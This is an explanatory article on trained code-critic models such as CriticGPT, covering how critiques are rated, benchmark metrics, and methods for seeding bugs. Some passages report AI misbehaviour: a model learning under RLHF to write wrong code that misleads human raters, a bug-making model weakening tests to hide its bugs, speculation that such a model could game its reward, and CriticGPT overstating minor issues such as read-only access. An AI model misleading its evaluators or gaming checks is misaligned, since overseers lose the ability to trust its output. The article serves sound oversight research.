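# Trained critic models for finding bugs in code

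## What a code critic is and why people train one

A code critic is a language model trained to read a program and write comments on what is wrong with it. It takes as input a task and a program meant to carry out that task. Its output, the critique, is plain text that quotes lines from the program and comments on each one, much as a human reviewer annotates a colleague's code.

The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-4 and trained on human ratings of critiques (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI built it mainly for the people whose job is to grade ChatGPT's answers, and secondarily for working programmers.

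### The "/safedir" example

One task in the CriticGPT paper asks for a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had originally set it as a security exercise for students and professional programmers. ChatGPT's solution, cut down to its essentials, works like this:

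```python
allowed = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
requested = os.path.abspath(path)
if not requested.startswith(allowed):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(requested, "r")
```

The calls to `abspath` turn a path into its full form and collapse any ".." steps, so a request for "/safedir/../etc/passwd" becomes "/etc/passwd" and the function refuses it. The bug is that `startswith` compares characters without checking where the directory's name ends. The path "/safedir2/passwords.txt" begins with "/safedir", so the function opens the file, even though "/safedir2" is a separate directory.

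CriticGPT quoted the line with the comparison and called the check insecure because users could get around it with similarly named directories or with symlinks (disk entries that point to a file or directory elsewhere). It recommended Python's `commonpath` function, which compares whole directory names, or a more robust method. The comment is useful because it points to the right line and explains how somebody could exploit it. Using `commonpath` would fix the "/safedir2" problem but not the symlink problem, because neither it nor `abspath` follows symlinks. A link inside "/safedir" could still lead out, so the repaired function would be only "partially secure" on Perry and colleagues' grading scale.

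The rest of the critique is weaker. CriticGPT flagged the function for opening files only for reading, on the grounds that users might need to write to them. The task description included nothing about writing, and read-only access is if anything safer. Another comment was that printing error messages could expose sensitive details and that catching every kind of error could cause trouble. These concerns have some merit but are much less serious than a broken access check. The last comment was only a request to address "these issues". McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that CriticGPT had overstated the severity of the lesser problems. They printed the full critique in an appendix, but OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), includes only the comment on `startswith`.

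The mistake in the program is common. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 12% of the 33 participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure solution to this exercise, compared with 29% of the 14 without one. The groups were small, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for experience. Still, the assistant often suggested checking whether the path started with "/safedir", and participants accepted the suggestion. Those who wrote insecure code reported more trust in the assistant than those who wrote secure code.

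Professionals make the same mistake. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) reports it in Filesystem, a program that gives AI assistants access to files on a computer. The security company Cymulate discovered that Filesystem accepted any path beginning with the approved directory's name. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()*, blamed a related function in Python's standard library for decades of security problems, including some in programs written specifically to prevent them.

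### Useful comments, false alarms and quibbles

A critic can miss a bug or report something that does not deserve attention. Recall is the share of bugs that the critic reports, and precision is the share of its comments that are correct. Suppose a program has four bugs and a critic writes five comments. Three of the comments each identify a different bug, and the other two are false. The critic's recall is three out of four, or 75%, and its precision is three out of five, or 60%.

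A hallucinated bug is a problem that the critic reports but the code does not have. A nitpick is a true comment too minor to be worth the reader's time. Nitpicks count as correct when precision is measured, so a critic could have perfect precision and still overwhelm its reader with them.

Another critique in the CriticGPT paper shows how hard hallucinated bugs can be to spot. The program under review, written by a participant in a study by Perry and colleagues, encrypts and decrypts messages. CriticGPT correctly objected that it throws away the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. It also objected to the name under which the program imports its encryption library, and claimed that a different name is preferred. McAleese and colleagues noted that at least one comment in the critique is a hallucinated bug, but did not identify it. It is probably the import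 comment, because the library, pycryptodome, installs under the name the program uses, and the "preferred" name belongs to a sister package. Both comments are worded with equal confidence, so a reader who does not know the library can't easily tell which one is wrong.

### Why human raters need help

OpenAI trained a critic because of how companies train assistants such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly.

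The procedure can only reward what the raters can see. If a rater approves a program with a hidden bug, the reward model learns to score such programs highly, and further training makes them more likely. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of CriticGPT that ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as the model becomes more accurate, which makes the raters' job harder.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's incorrect code harder for people to catch. Ten students with Python experience judged programs that a seven-billion-parameter model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The students accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs written before the model's reinforcement learning and 47.9% of those written after it, while the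 share of programs that worked barely changed.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the earlier ones, which led the students to read the code less and test it more. The faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed the students' tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program failed the first test a student tried but passed 58.3% of the suite.

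The experiment has limited relevance to commercial training because Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because the students also relied on a few simple tests. It agreed with the students' judgments almost as well as the students agreed with each other. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong programs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the programs misleading.

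Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can supervise a model on work they find hard to judge. A critic is one proposed solution, based on the assumption that checking a reported bug is easier than finding it. The "/safedir" comment fits this assumption well, because a rater who would never have thought of "/safedir2" can try it in a minute once somebody suggests it. The comment about the encryption library fits less well, because refuting it takes knowledge the rater may not have.

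McAleese and colleagues also openly assumed that if raters catch more bugs, their ratings will produce a better model. A direct test, which they judged too expensive, would train one model on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then compare the programs the two models write. They noted that the assumption might fail because a critic could introduce its own errors into the ratings, and training would reinforce those errors if they were consistent.

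Code was a natural place to start because people can often settle whether a reported bug is real, which is harder for a complaint about an essay or a conversation. Buggy code also does practical damage. McAleese and colleagues had a longer-term reason too, since OpenAI planned to have AI systems do AI safety research, much of which would be programming.

### The forerunner: critics for summaries

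The idea of training a model to write critiques for human judges predates CriticGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried it on summaries, each covering one aspect of a short story, an encyclopedia entry or a web article. They collected human-written critiques of such summaries and trained language models to imitate them. Unlike CriticGPT, these critics were not trained with RLHF.

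To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the group also found more major and critical ones.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether people were simply accepting whatever the model offered. They had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw and record what it was. Assisted readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for unassisted readers. The writers of those summaries also judged whether each objection was valid, and they accepted 71% with assistance and 73% without. So the gain was real, though assisted readers still missed more than half of the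 planted flaws.

People understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to judge one, which left the critic little room to help. Whether an omission counts as a flaw is also often a matter of opinion. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that some of the objections people found with the critic's help were nitpicks, and they suggested programming as a harder task with a more objective standard of correctness.

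A model may be able to classify an answer as flawed without being able to write down what the flaw is. To measure the difference, researchers had a model produce two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, they kept the answer that the model, acting as a classifier, rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and they kept the answer with the less serious valid objection, as judged by a person. If the classifier picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

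On summaries, the classifier picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) interpreted this as a sign that models can detect problems that they cannot or do not describe, which would be worrying for anyone hoping to use them to supervise a model that might hide its mistakes. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because critiques did better than the classifier on two artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues also noted that a classifier could mark an answer down because it recognised a careless author's writing style, without detecting any particular flaw.

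The results were different for code. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether someone had deliberately put a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's score is evidently a poor guide to what a critic can find, and McAleese and colleagues left the question of unspoken knowledge open.

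### The other "critic" in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning, unrelated to written comments. An "actor" model chooses actions, and a "critic" model estimates how well they will turn out. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied this arrangement to programming. Its actor writes a program one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its critic reads the task and the program and predicts whether the program will fail to compile, crash, fail a test, or pass every test.

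The critic's predictions help train the actor. Testing a program produces a single reward, from −1 if the code does not compile to +1 if it passes every test. Le and colleagues subtracted the reward of a baseline program so that an imperfect attempt could still count as progress. But one reward for a whole program makes it hard to tell which part was at fault, and a single misplaced space can break a Python program. So they weighted the reward at each token by the probability that the critic, at that point in the program, assigned to the actual outcome. When the trained system writes new programs, a similar critic helps select promising fragments to build on and failed attempts to repair.

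In reinforcement learning terms, CriticGPT is the actor, because it generates text and training rewards it for doing so well. CodeRL's critic produces no text that a person could read or dispute. The part of CriticGPT's training that most resembles it is the reward model, which reads a critique and returns a number.

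## What counts as a good critique

Training a critic to write better critiques requires deciding which critiques are better. McAleese and colleagues illustrated why this is difficult with two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes two minor points without error.

A rater who had to give each critique a single mark might well give both a middling one. Nobody could then tell from the marks that the critic that found the bug needs to stop inventing problems, while the one that made only minor points needs to start finding bugs. The critique with only minor points scores higher on precision, at 100% against 50%, but the one that found the bug scores higher on recall. Which critique is better also depends on the reader. Someone who can run the program may dismiss the false claim in a minute, but someone who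 takes comments on trust may mark down code that works.

### The rating form

McAleese and colleagues recruited raters from the pool of contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers and had them score several qualities of each critique separately, from 1 to 7. On every question except the last, a 4 meant that the rater was unsure.

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug inclusion: does the critique point out one particular bug, described to the rater? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
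| Comprehensiveness: does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem (a hallucinated bug)? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

Bug inclusion and comprehensiveness both resemble recall. For bug inclusion, the rater reads a description of a known bug, written by the person who inserted or first caught it, and checks whether the critique mentions that bug. Comprehensiveness covers every clear and severe problem, including those nobody has described. It is harder to judge because raters will not mark a critique down for missing a bug they have not noticed themselves.

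The questions about nitpicks and fake problems measure precision only roughly. Both are about whether a critique contains at least one, so a critique that reports nine real bugs and one fake problem could get the same 7 for fake problems as a critique that reports ten fake ones. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to score higher on bug inclusion and comprehensiveness, but were also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. A critic could therefore raise its scores for bug inclusion and comprehensiveness just by writing more.

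Bug inclusion also has a weakness. For most of the project, the team's main measure was bug inclusion on seeded bugs, which people had put into the code deliberately. The critic trained with RLHF learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among these bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on seeded bugs than on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made itself and raters had caught.

### Comparing critiques four at a time

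Raters saw four critiques of the same program at once and did not know who or what had written each one. They saw the critiques together because people are more consistent when they compare things side by side than when they score them on separate occasions. McAleese and colleagues therefore looked at which critique in each of the six possible pairs scored higher on a given question, rather than at the scores themselves. A critique that gets 2 for comprehensiveness beats one that gets 1, although both scores are poor.

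To summarise the pairs, the researchers used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each source of critiques has a rating, R, and the gap between two ratings gives the probability that a rater will prefer one source to the other:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%. The ratings are fitted to match the observed preferences as closely as possible, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss.

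For example, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time on natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught. The odds are 0.628 to 0.372, or about 1.69 to 1. The formula sets the odds equal to 10 raised to the power of the rating gap divided by 400, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.69), or about 91 points. If another critic were rated 91 points below the human reviewers, the rating model would predict that raters prefer CriticGPT to that critic about 74% of the time, even if nobody had compared the two.

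This prediction assumes that preferences fall along a single scale, which is questionable when one rater cares most about serious bugs and another about false claims. The ratings are also relative, so a critic can lead by 91 points even if both critics miss most of the bugs.

### Where raters agree

McAleese and colleagues checked how often two raters agreed. Agreement was clearly highest on bug inclusion, presumably because it is nearly a question of fact, and lower on comprehensiveness and nitpicks. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers that had received low ratings.

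Raters agreed significantly more on overall preference when the code contained a seeded bug and they had a description of it. The description may not be the only cause, since the two sets of programs differed in other ways too, and seeded bugs tend to be more severe. But it plausibly helped, because a rater who knows about one real bug has something definite to look for and is less likely to judge on style or be swayed by an obscure claim that is hard to check.

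The reward model learns from raters' overall rankings of critiques, which are the judgments raters find hardest to agree on. If two raters would rank the same critiques differently, the reward model gets contradictory training data. Describing a known bug to the raters makes their rankings more consistent while still leaving the overall judgment to them.

The team also trained critics using only ratings of unmodified code. In an automated version of the human ratings that used GPT-4, these critics did much worse on both seeded and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspected that lower agreement between raters had produced a worse reward model. Another possible reason they mentioned is that many unmodified answers contain no severe bug, so critiques of them offer less to learn from.

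Later work on automated judges supports this. In *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a language model checked whether a review covered particular issues from a prepared list, and its verdicts matched human judgment about 90% of the time. When a model instead gave reviews a subjective score, the scores agreed poorly with experts' preferences.

### Useful comments and noise

A critic may also make good comments that have nothing to do with the bug on file. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tried to give credit for these. They started from real bugs in open-source Python projects and traced each one back to the pull request that had introduced it. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which others review before merging it.) Critics reviewed the pull request without being told about the bug, and a language model then gave each comment one of three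 labels:

- **Bug hit:** the comment identifies the known bug or relates directly to it.
- **Valid suggestion:** the comment makes a sound point about something else, such as style, speed or an unusual input.
- **Noise:** the comment is wrong, irrelevant or impossible to act on.

From these labels they calculated two new measures:

```
usefulness rate       = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments
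signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / noise
```

A critic's score depends heavily on the measure used. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reviewed each change in a single pass, its precision was 3.56% and its usefulness rate was 83.63%. The published percentages imply about 1,320 comments on 174 pull requests, of which 47 were bug hits, about 1,057 were valid suggestions and 216 were noise. Precision counts the valid suggestions as failures, while the usefulness rate gives each one the same credit as finding the bug.

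The signal-to-noise ratio is the usefulness rate in another form, so both rank critics in the same order. A usefulness rate of 83.63% leaves 16.37% noise, and dividing the first by the second gives the reported ratio of 5.11.

A more serious problem is that the judge decides whether a suggestion is valid without seeing the code under review. Its prompt includes a description of the known bug, a list of the files changed in the fix, and the comment. The judge can therefore tell fairly well whether a comment matches the known bug, but it often can't check whether any other comment is true. Zeng and colleagues described a tool that hallucinated a bug. It warned of a possible error when a program unpacked a certain variable, but the same commit had built that variable in a way that made the error impossible. To a judge without the code, the warning would look sensible.

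In November 2026 the team revised the benchmark as *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), dropping the signal-to-noise ratio and having three different models judge the same comments. For single-pass reviews by GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the usefulness rate was 36.6%, 74.8% or 95.5% depending on the judge, while the share of known bugs found ranged only from 21.3% to 25.9%. Their verdicts more or less agreed on whether the critic had found the bug, but hardly at all on how many of its other comments were worth reading.

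People had trouble with the labels too. Three expert developers each labelled 60 comments, and any two of them chose the same label between 48% and 75% of the time.

One result even changed direction between the two versions. In March, asking a critic to re-examine its review for missed bugs raised recall but lowered the usefulness rate, from 83.63% to 66.10% for GPT-5.2. In November, it raised both, possibly because the judge's revised instructions reserved "noise" for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, though the critic's instructions had also changed.

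A critic can also have a high usefulness rate but very low recall. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, had an average usefulness rate of 78.0% in the revised benchmark but found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

### Bugs that are not on the list

Measuring recall against known bugs avoids most of this argument over usefulness, but it gives a critic no credit for finding a real bug that nobody has recorded. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much this matters. It had ten AI models search for bugs in 20 software projects, using the versions from the start of 2025. Those versions contained 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

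Precision against the list appears to understate how many of the models' reports were correct. No model scored above 8.1%, but a panel of models, instructed to demonstrate each bug by triggering it, confirmed 84% of a sample of the findings that were not on the list. Because the panel included some of the models under test, the researchers also graded 180 findings by hand without knowing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with the panel in 93% of the 131 cases where both reached a definite conclusion.

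The list was incomplete because maintainers had not finished fixing old bugs. Paina and colleagues estimated that even a perfect critic, one that reported exactly the bugs people would fix within five to ten years, would have a precision of only 26% to 47%. Precision measured this way depends as much on how thoroughly people have searched the code as on how often the critic is right.

A bug can be real but not worth anyone's time. Paina and colleagues estimated that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the models reported would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Some of these may be important bugs that no one has noticed, but others are probably nitpicks. A panel that only checks whether a bug exists cannot tell the two apart.

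*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports recall but not precision, because a comment outside the reference list may still be valid. This avoids a misleading precision figure, but the study then has no measure of how many comments were wrong.

### Recall within the first few comments

A critic could raise its recall by listing every conceivable problem, but few people would read the whole list. Recall@k counts only the bugs found in the critic's top k comments, which a reader is likely to see. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) uses it for CRBugBench, a benchmark in which critics rank their own comments by severity. Recall@5 there is the share of pull requests for which the known bug appears among the critic's first five comments. A smaller k represents a reader with less time.

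False alarms within the five-report limit do not lower recall@5. A critic that reports the known bug and four hallucinated ones scores the same as one that reports only the known bug. Yang and colleagues therefore described their results as recovery of known bugs rather than overall usefulness.

The survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) distinguishes two definitions of recall@k. The first counts a code change as a success if at least one valid comment appears among the top k. The second, which is standard in search engines, is the share of all relevant comments that appear among the top k. If a change has four bugs and the first five comments cover one of them, recall@5 is 100% by the first definition and 25% by the second. The definitions are equivalent only when each change has a single known bug.

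### Whether authors act on a comment

Companies that use critics on real code often count how many comments the programmers act on. The count needs no list of bugs and no judge, and it reflects the opinion of somebody who knows the code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of measure to more than 50,000 comments that AI agents had left on GitHub. It counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or replied that they had dealt with the problem.

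Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The most common explanations given were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the author had written the code that way on purpose. But most unresolved comments had received no reply, so the reasons for ignoring them are unknown.

The strongest predictor of whether a comment was resolved was whether it included a code suggestion, and long, complex comments were less likely to be resolved. A code author may accept a trivial correction because it takes little effort and postpone a serious one because it requires a redesign. A company that chose its critic by resolution rate could therefore pick the one that makes the easiest requests.

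The result also depends on who wrote the code. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of automated reviews on GitHub, newcomers to a project addressed 16% of valid comments, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced contributors. The same critic could therefore appear almost five times as useful on a team of newcomers as on a team of highly experienced contributors.

Finally, a review comment can be marked as resolved while the bug remains. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. If somebody reformats the line, GitHub may mark the comment as outdated, although the function behaves as before. If somebody then blocks negative numbers, the function rejects the reviewer's example of −3 but still accepts zero. Alenezi built artificial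 revision histories from small Python programs to test a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed. In the versions where the problem was still present, the comment counted as resolved under this rule 72.9% of the time.

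## Getting code whose bugs are known

Raters can score bug inclusion only if someone has already found and described a bug in the program. OpenAI had a steady supply of programs written by ChatGPT but no record of their bugs, so it paid people to insert bugs by hand. More recent projects train models to insert them.

### The trouble with ordinary answers

Having people rate critics' reviews of unmodified ChatGPT answers would be simpler, but McAleese and colleagues pointed out that many of these answers have no severe bug to find. Without a known bug to look for, raters may also overlook serious problems or be unable to check an obscure claim.

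Existing collections of bugs would have solved some of these problems, but the team wanted buggy code that resembled ChatGPT's own. They also wanted a method that would extend to long, open-ended tasks with no automatic test of correctness.

### How tampering works

Their solution, which they called tampering, starts with a real ChatGPT answer that is at least half Python by line count. The researchers kept the largest block of code and discarded the rest of the answer. A contractor then worked through these steps:

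1. Edit the code to add a subtle bug.
2. Write an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. Run a current critic on the altered program three times. If it finds the bug every time, make the bug harder to spot.
4. Compare several critiques of the altered program, already knowing what they ought to mention.

In the paper's illustration, the task is to write a function that makes a list of *n* lists. The contractor changed one line:

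```python
return [[] for _ in range(n)]   # ChatGPT's version
return [[]] * n                 # after tampering
```

For *n* = 3, both versions return a value that prints as a list of three empty lists, so printing the result wouldn't reveal the bug. ChatGPT's version creates three separate lists, while the altered one contains the same list three times, so adding an item to the first adds it to all of them. The contractor explained that the code creates multiple references to one list.

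The rule in the third step was fairly lenient, because a bug still qualified if the critic caught it in two runs out of three. McAleese and colleagues also did not strictly enforce the rule. Even so, they found that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for the research team. They replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so the contractors designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT. A critic's score on these bugs probably understates how often it would catch an average bug.

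The published token counts imply that the training data contained about 7,300 tampered programs and 5,700 unmodified ones. By this count, about 56% of the programs were tampered with, though the paper calls that share a large majority. The tampered programs averaged about 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines.

The main evidence that the extra work was worthwhile is that critics trained without any tampered code performed poorly. That comparison has two weaknesses. It relies on GPT-4's ratings, and the team did not report whether they replaced the missing programs with more unmodified ones. If they did not, these critics had less than half as many programs to learn from, which could account for part of the gap.

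### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of programs. Human Inserted Bugs consists of tampered programs that they kept out of training. Human Detected Bugs consists of ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem, so its bugs occurred naturally.

The inserted bugs are more severe on average than the detected bugs and harder for people to catch. To measure difficulty, the team had contractors write critiques of programs with both kinds of bug, and other raters judged whether each critique was comprehensive. A larger share of the critiques were judged comprehensive for the detected bugs, as expected, since someone had already noticed those bugs.

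The detected bugs are more realistic than the inserted ones, but they are a biased sample of ChatGPT's mistakes because they exclude every mistake the original raters overlooked. OpenAI built the critic to help with those overlooked mistakes. The inserted bugs may be as difficult as the overlooked ones, but they are not necessarily the same kinds of bugs.

Because the inserted bugs differed in kind from the detected ones, CriticGPT learned to omit errors that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search procedure that OpenAI later added to lengthen its critiques, it could therefore do worse than ChatGPT at covering the problems in the detected set. Two other causes, according to the researchers, were that training had made the critic more cautious and that the production version of ChatGPT had received more training overall. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on the detected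 bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, so practice on inserted bugs did help with natural ones.

Other researchers have found that seeded bugs are easier to catch than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code. The models saw two versions of each design, one with a real mistake made by a language model and one with a mutant, a small automatic change such as a swapped operator. They missed the real mistake in 28 of 504 reviews and the mutant in 9 of 504. A plausible explanation is that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a language model's mistake is part of code written to look right.

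*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap in bug fixing. Given only the task and the faulty program, GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the bugs that annotators had put into correct Python solutions. On the same tasks, it repaired fewer than 20% of the incorrect programs that two smaller models had produced on their own. A model that has misunderstood the task may get several things wrong at once, while an annotator who edits a correct solution leaves most of it intact.

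These results do not contradict OpenAI's, because the bugs were selected differently. OpenAI's contractors tried to insert bugs that a critic would miss, while its natural bugs were ones that people had already caught. How hard bugs are to find depends at least as much on how they were selected as on whether they are seeded or natural.

### Does tampering leave traces?

Editing a program may change its style as well as its behaviour. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of security flaws that a language model inserted into code from GitHub, acknowledges that models might rely on such changes. A critic could then score well by detecting that one line does not match its surroundings, which would not help it find natural bugs.

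The same benchmark also treats the original code as flawless, a problem common to seeded bugs. If a model correctly reports a flaw that was already there, the report is counted as a false alarm. OpenAI's human raters could give credit for such a report if they recognised that it was correct.

McAleese and colleagues looked for traces of tampering by training classifiers to distinguish tampered programs from untouched ones. Each classifier estimated the probability that a program was good. The team trained the classifiers on pairs of good and bad code, and added a large amount of both from other sources to make them as accurate as possible. Small classifiers still performed poorly, and accuracy improved smoothly with model size.

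The small classifiers failed, which suggests that the tampering left no obvious marks, because a small model could have learned to spot those. The larger classifiers may have succeeded by understanding the bugs or by recognising subtle habits of the contractors, and their accuracy would be the same either way.

A classifier's mistakes would also be a poor way to pick difficult training examples, because critics caught about half of the bugs that the largest classifier was most confidently wrong about.

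### Having models make the bugs

Tampering takes a skilled person's time for every program. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs instead, and thought it plausible that these bugs would be closer to an assistant's usual mistakes.

Asking a model to insert bugs tends to produce poor ones. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that models often inserted simple, conspicuous errors. In an existing collection of bugs made by GPT-4, one program stored the text "bug introduction" in a variable. The researchers instead trained a model on pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people. At first the model often returned the correct program unchanged, so they had it write only the lines to change. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) similarly trains a bug-making model on real bug fixes in reverse.

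Another approach is to collect bugs that AI agents introduce by accident, rather than asking them to write bugs. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had agents add features to existing software and collected the cases where the changes broke its tests. A repair model trained on 1,200 of these bugs did about 2% better than models trained on other collections of up to 3,000 bugs.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a single model make bugs and repair them. The model starts with a whole software project, works out how to run the tests, and writes a change that breaks something. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage, to imitate a bug that the project's tests missed. The same model must then repair the project, and its only description of the problem is the set of test changes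 needed to undo the weakening.

A program checks every bug before the model tries to repair it. The chosen tests must pass on the original project, and some must fail once the bug is in place. If the bug spans several files, the checker restores each file separately and confirms that at least one failing test then passes, to rule out files that have nothing to do with the bug.

The bug-maker's reward depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed, typically out of eight:

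```
reward = −1              if the bug fails the checks
reward = −0.8            if s = 0 or s = 1
reward = 1 − 1.8 × s     otherwise
```

A bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.775, one that it repairs half the time gets 0.1, and one that it never repairs gets −0.8. The reward is therefore highest for bugs that the model can fix but rarely does. OpenAI's rule that a critic should miss a bug at least once in three tries had a similar purpose, though it set no upper limit on difficulty.

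This reward made little difference. When Wei and colleagues instead rewarded every bug that passed the checks equally, the trained model did almost as well, perhaps because the bug-maker can learn little from a single number about why a bug was hard. The instructions to the bug-maker mattered more. A plain request for bugs led to one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The model learned more from bugs made by deleting substantial pieces of code, and most when some bugs also came from undoing past changes to the project.

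When the model tried to fix a project and left it broken in a new way, the researchers also gave it the result as a new bug to fix. These bugs resemble natural ones more closely than bugs made by deleting code do, because the model made them while trying to write correct code.

The trained model solved 10.4 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and 7.8 points more of those in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also did better than the same model trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

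Wei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently clever bug-maker could, in theory, earn high rewards without teaching the repairer anything. It could add code that fails at random with whatever probability earns the most reward, then scramble the rest of the project so that nobody could find the addition. It could also keep using one kind of bug and hide it a little better each time. To make these strategies less likely, they recommended drawing on varied real code and stopping training before the bug-maker strays far from its original instructions.

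A stronger model can help distinguish a hard bug from an unreasonable one. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model that attempts the same repairs as the student. It also trains the bug-maker to produce problems the student can learn from. In one project, this training raised the teacher's success from one attempt in four to all four, while the student's stayed at two in four. The new bug was hard for the student, but the teacher could show how to fix it.

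### When passing the checks is not enough

Choi and colleagues studied what happens when tests are the only check on a model that adds bugs to code. They had a seven-billion-parameter model alternate between adding bugs to correct Python functions and repairing them. A bug was valid if the program still ran but failed at least one test. The model received a full reward for adding a bug when one to three of four repair attempts succeeded.

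This reward does not depend on whether anyone would make such a mistake. During training, the bugs became harder and the model became better at repairing them. Its performance on bugs from other sources rose at first and then declined, with the largest decline on bugs that people had written or edited. The researchers called this distribution drift, meaning that the generated bugs became less realistic and the repairer adapted to them. Using separate models to create and repair bugs did not remove the drift, which suggests that the reward caused it.

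The proposed remedy, anchored self-play, uses a reference collection of 900 bugs in two ways. The repairer sometimes practises on a reference bug instead of a newly made one. The bug-maker also gets extra reward when its edit is more similar to the reference edits than its recent edits have been. To measure similarity, a separate model converts each edit into a list of numbers, which the program compares with the lists for the five closest reference edits.

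The table below gives the percentage of bugs that each version repaired on 127 test tasks. The last two sources before the average contain natural mistakes by a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-20b.

| Source of the bug | Before training | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People editing correct code | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| People editing a model's faulty code | 30.8 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
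| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

Ordinary self-play still beat the untrained model on every source, so drift had not erased its gains by the point in training these scores come from. But when Choi and colleagues started from a different model, self-play scored slightly lower than the untrained version on bugs that people had put into correct code, at 50.8% against 51.6%.

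Practice on reference bugs alone raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9%, but using both raised it to 36.1%. Most of that improvement was on the models' natural mistakes. On bugs that people had inserted into correct code, anchoring added 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 127 programs.

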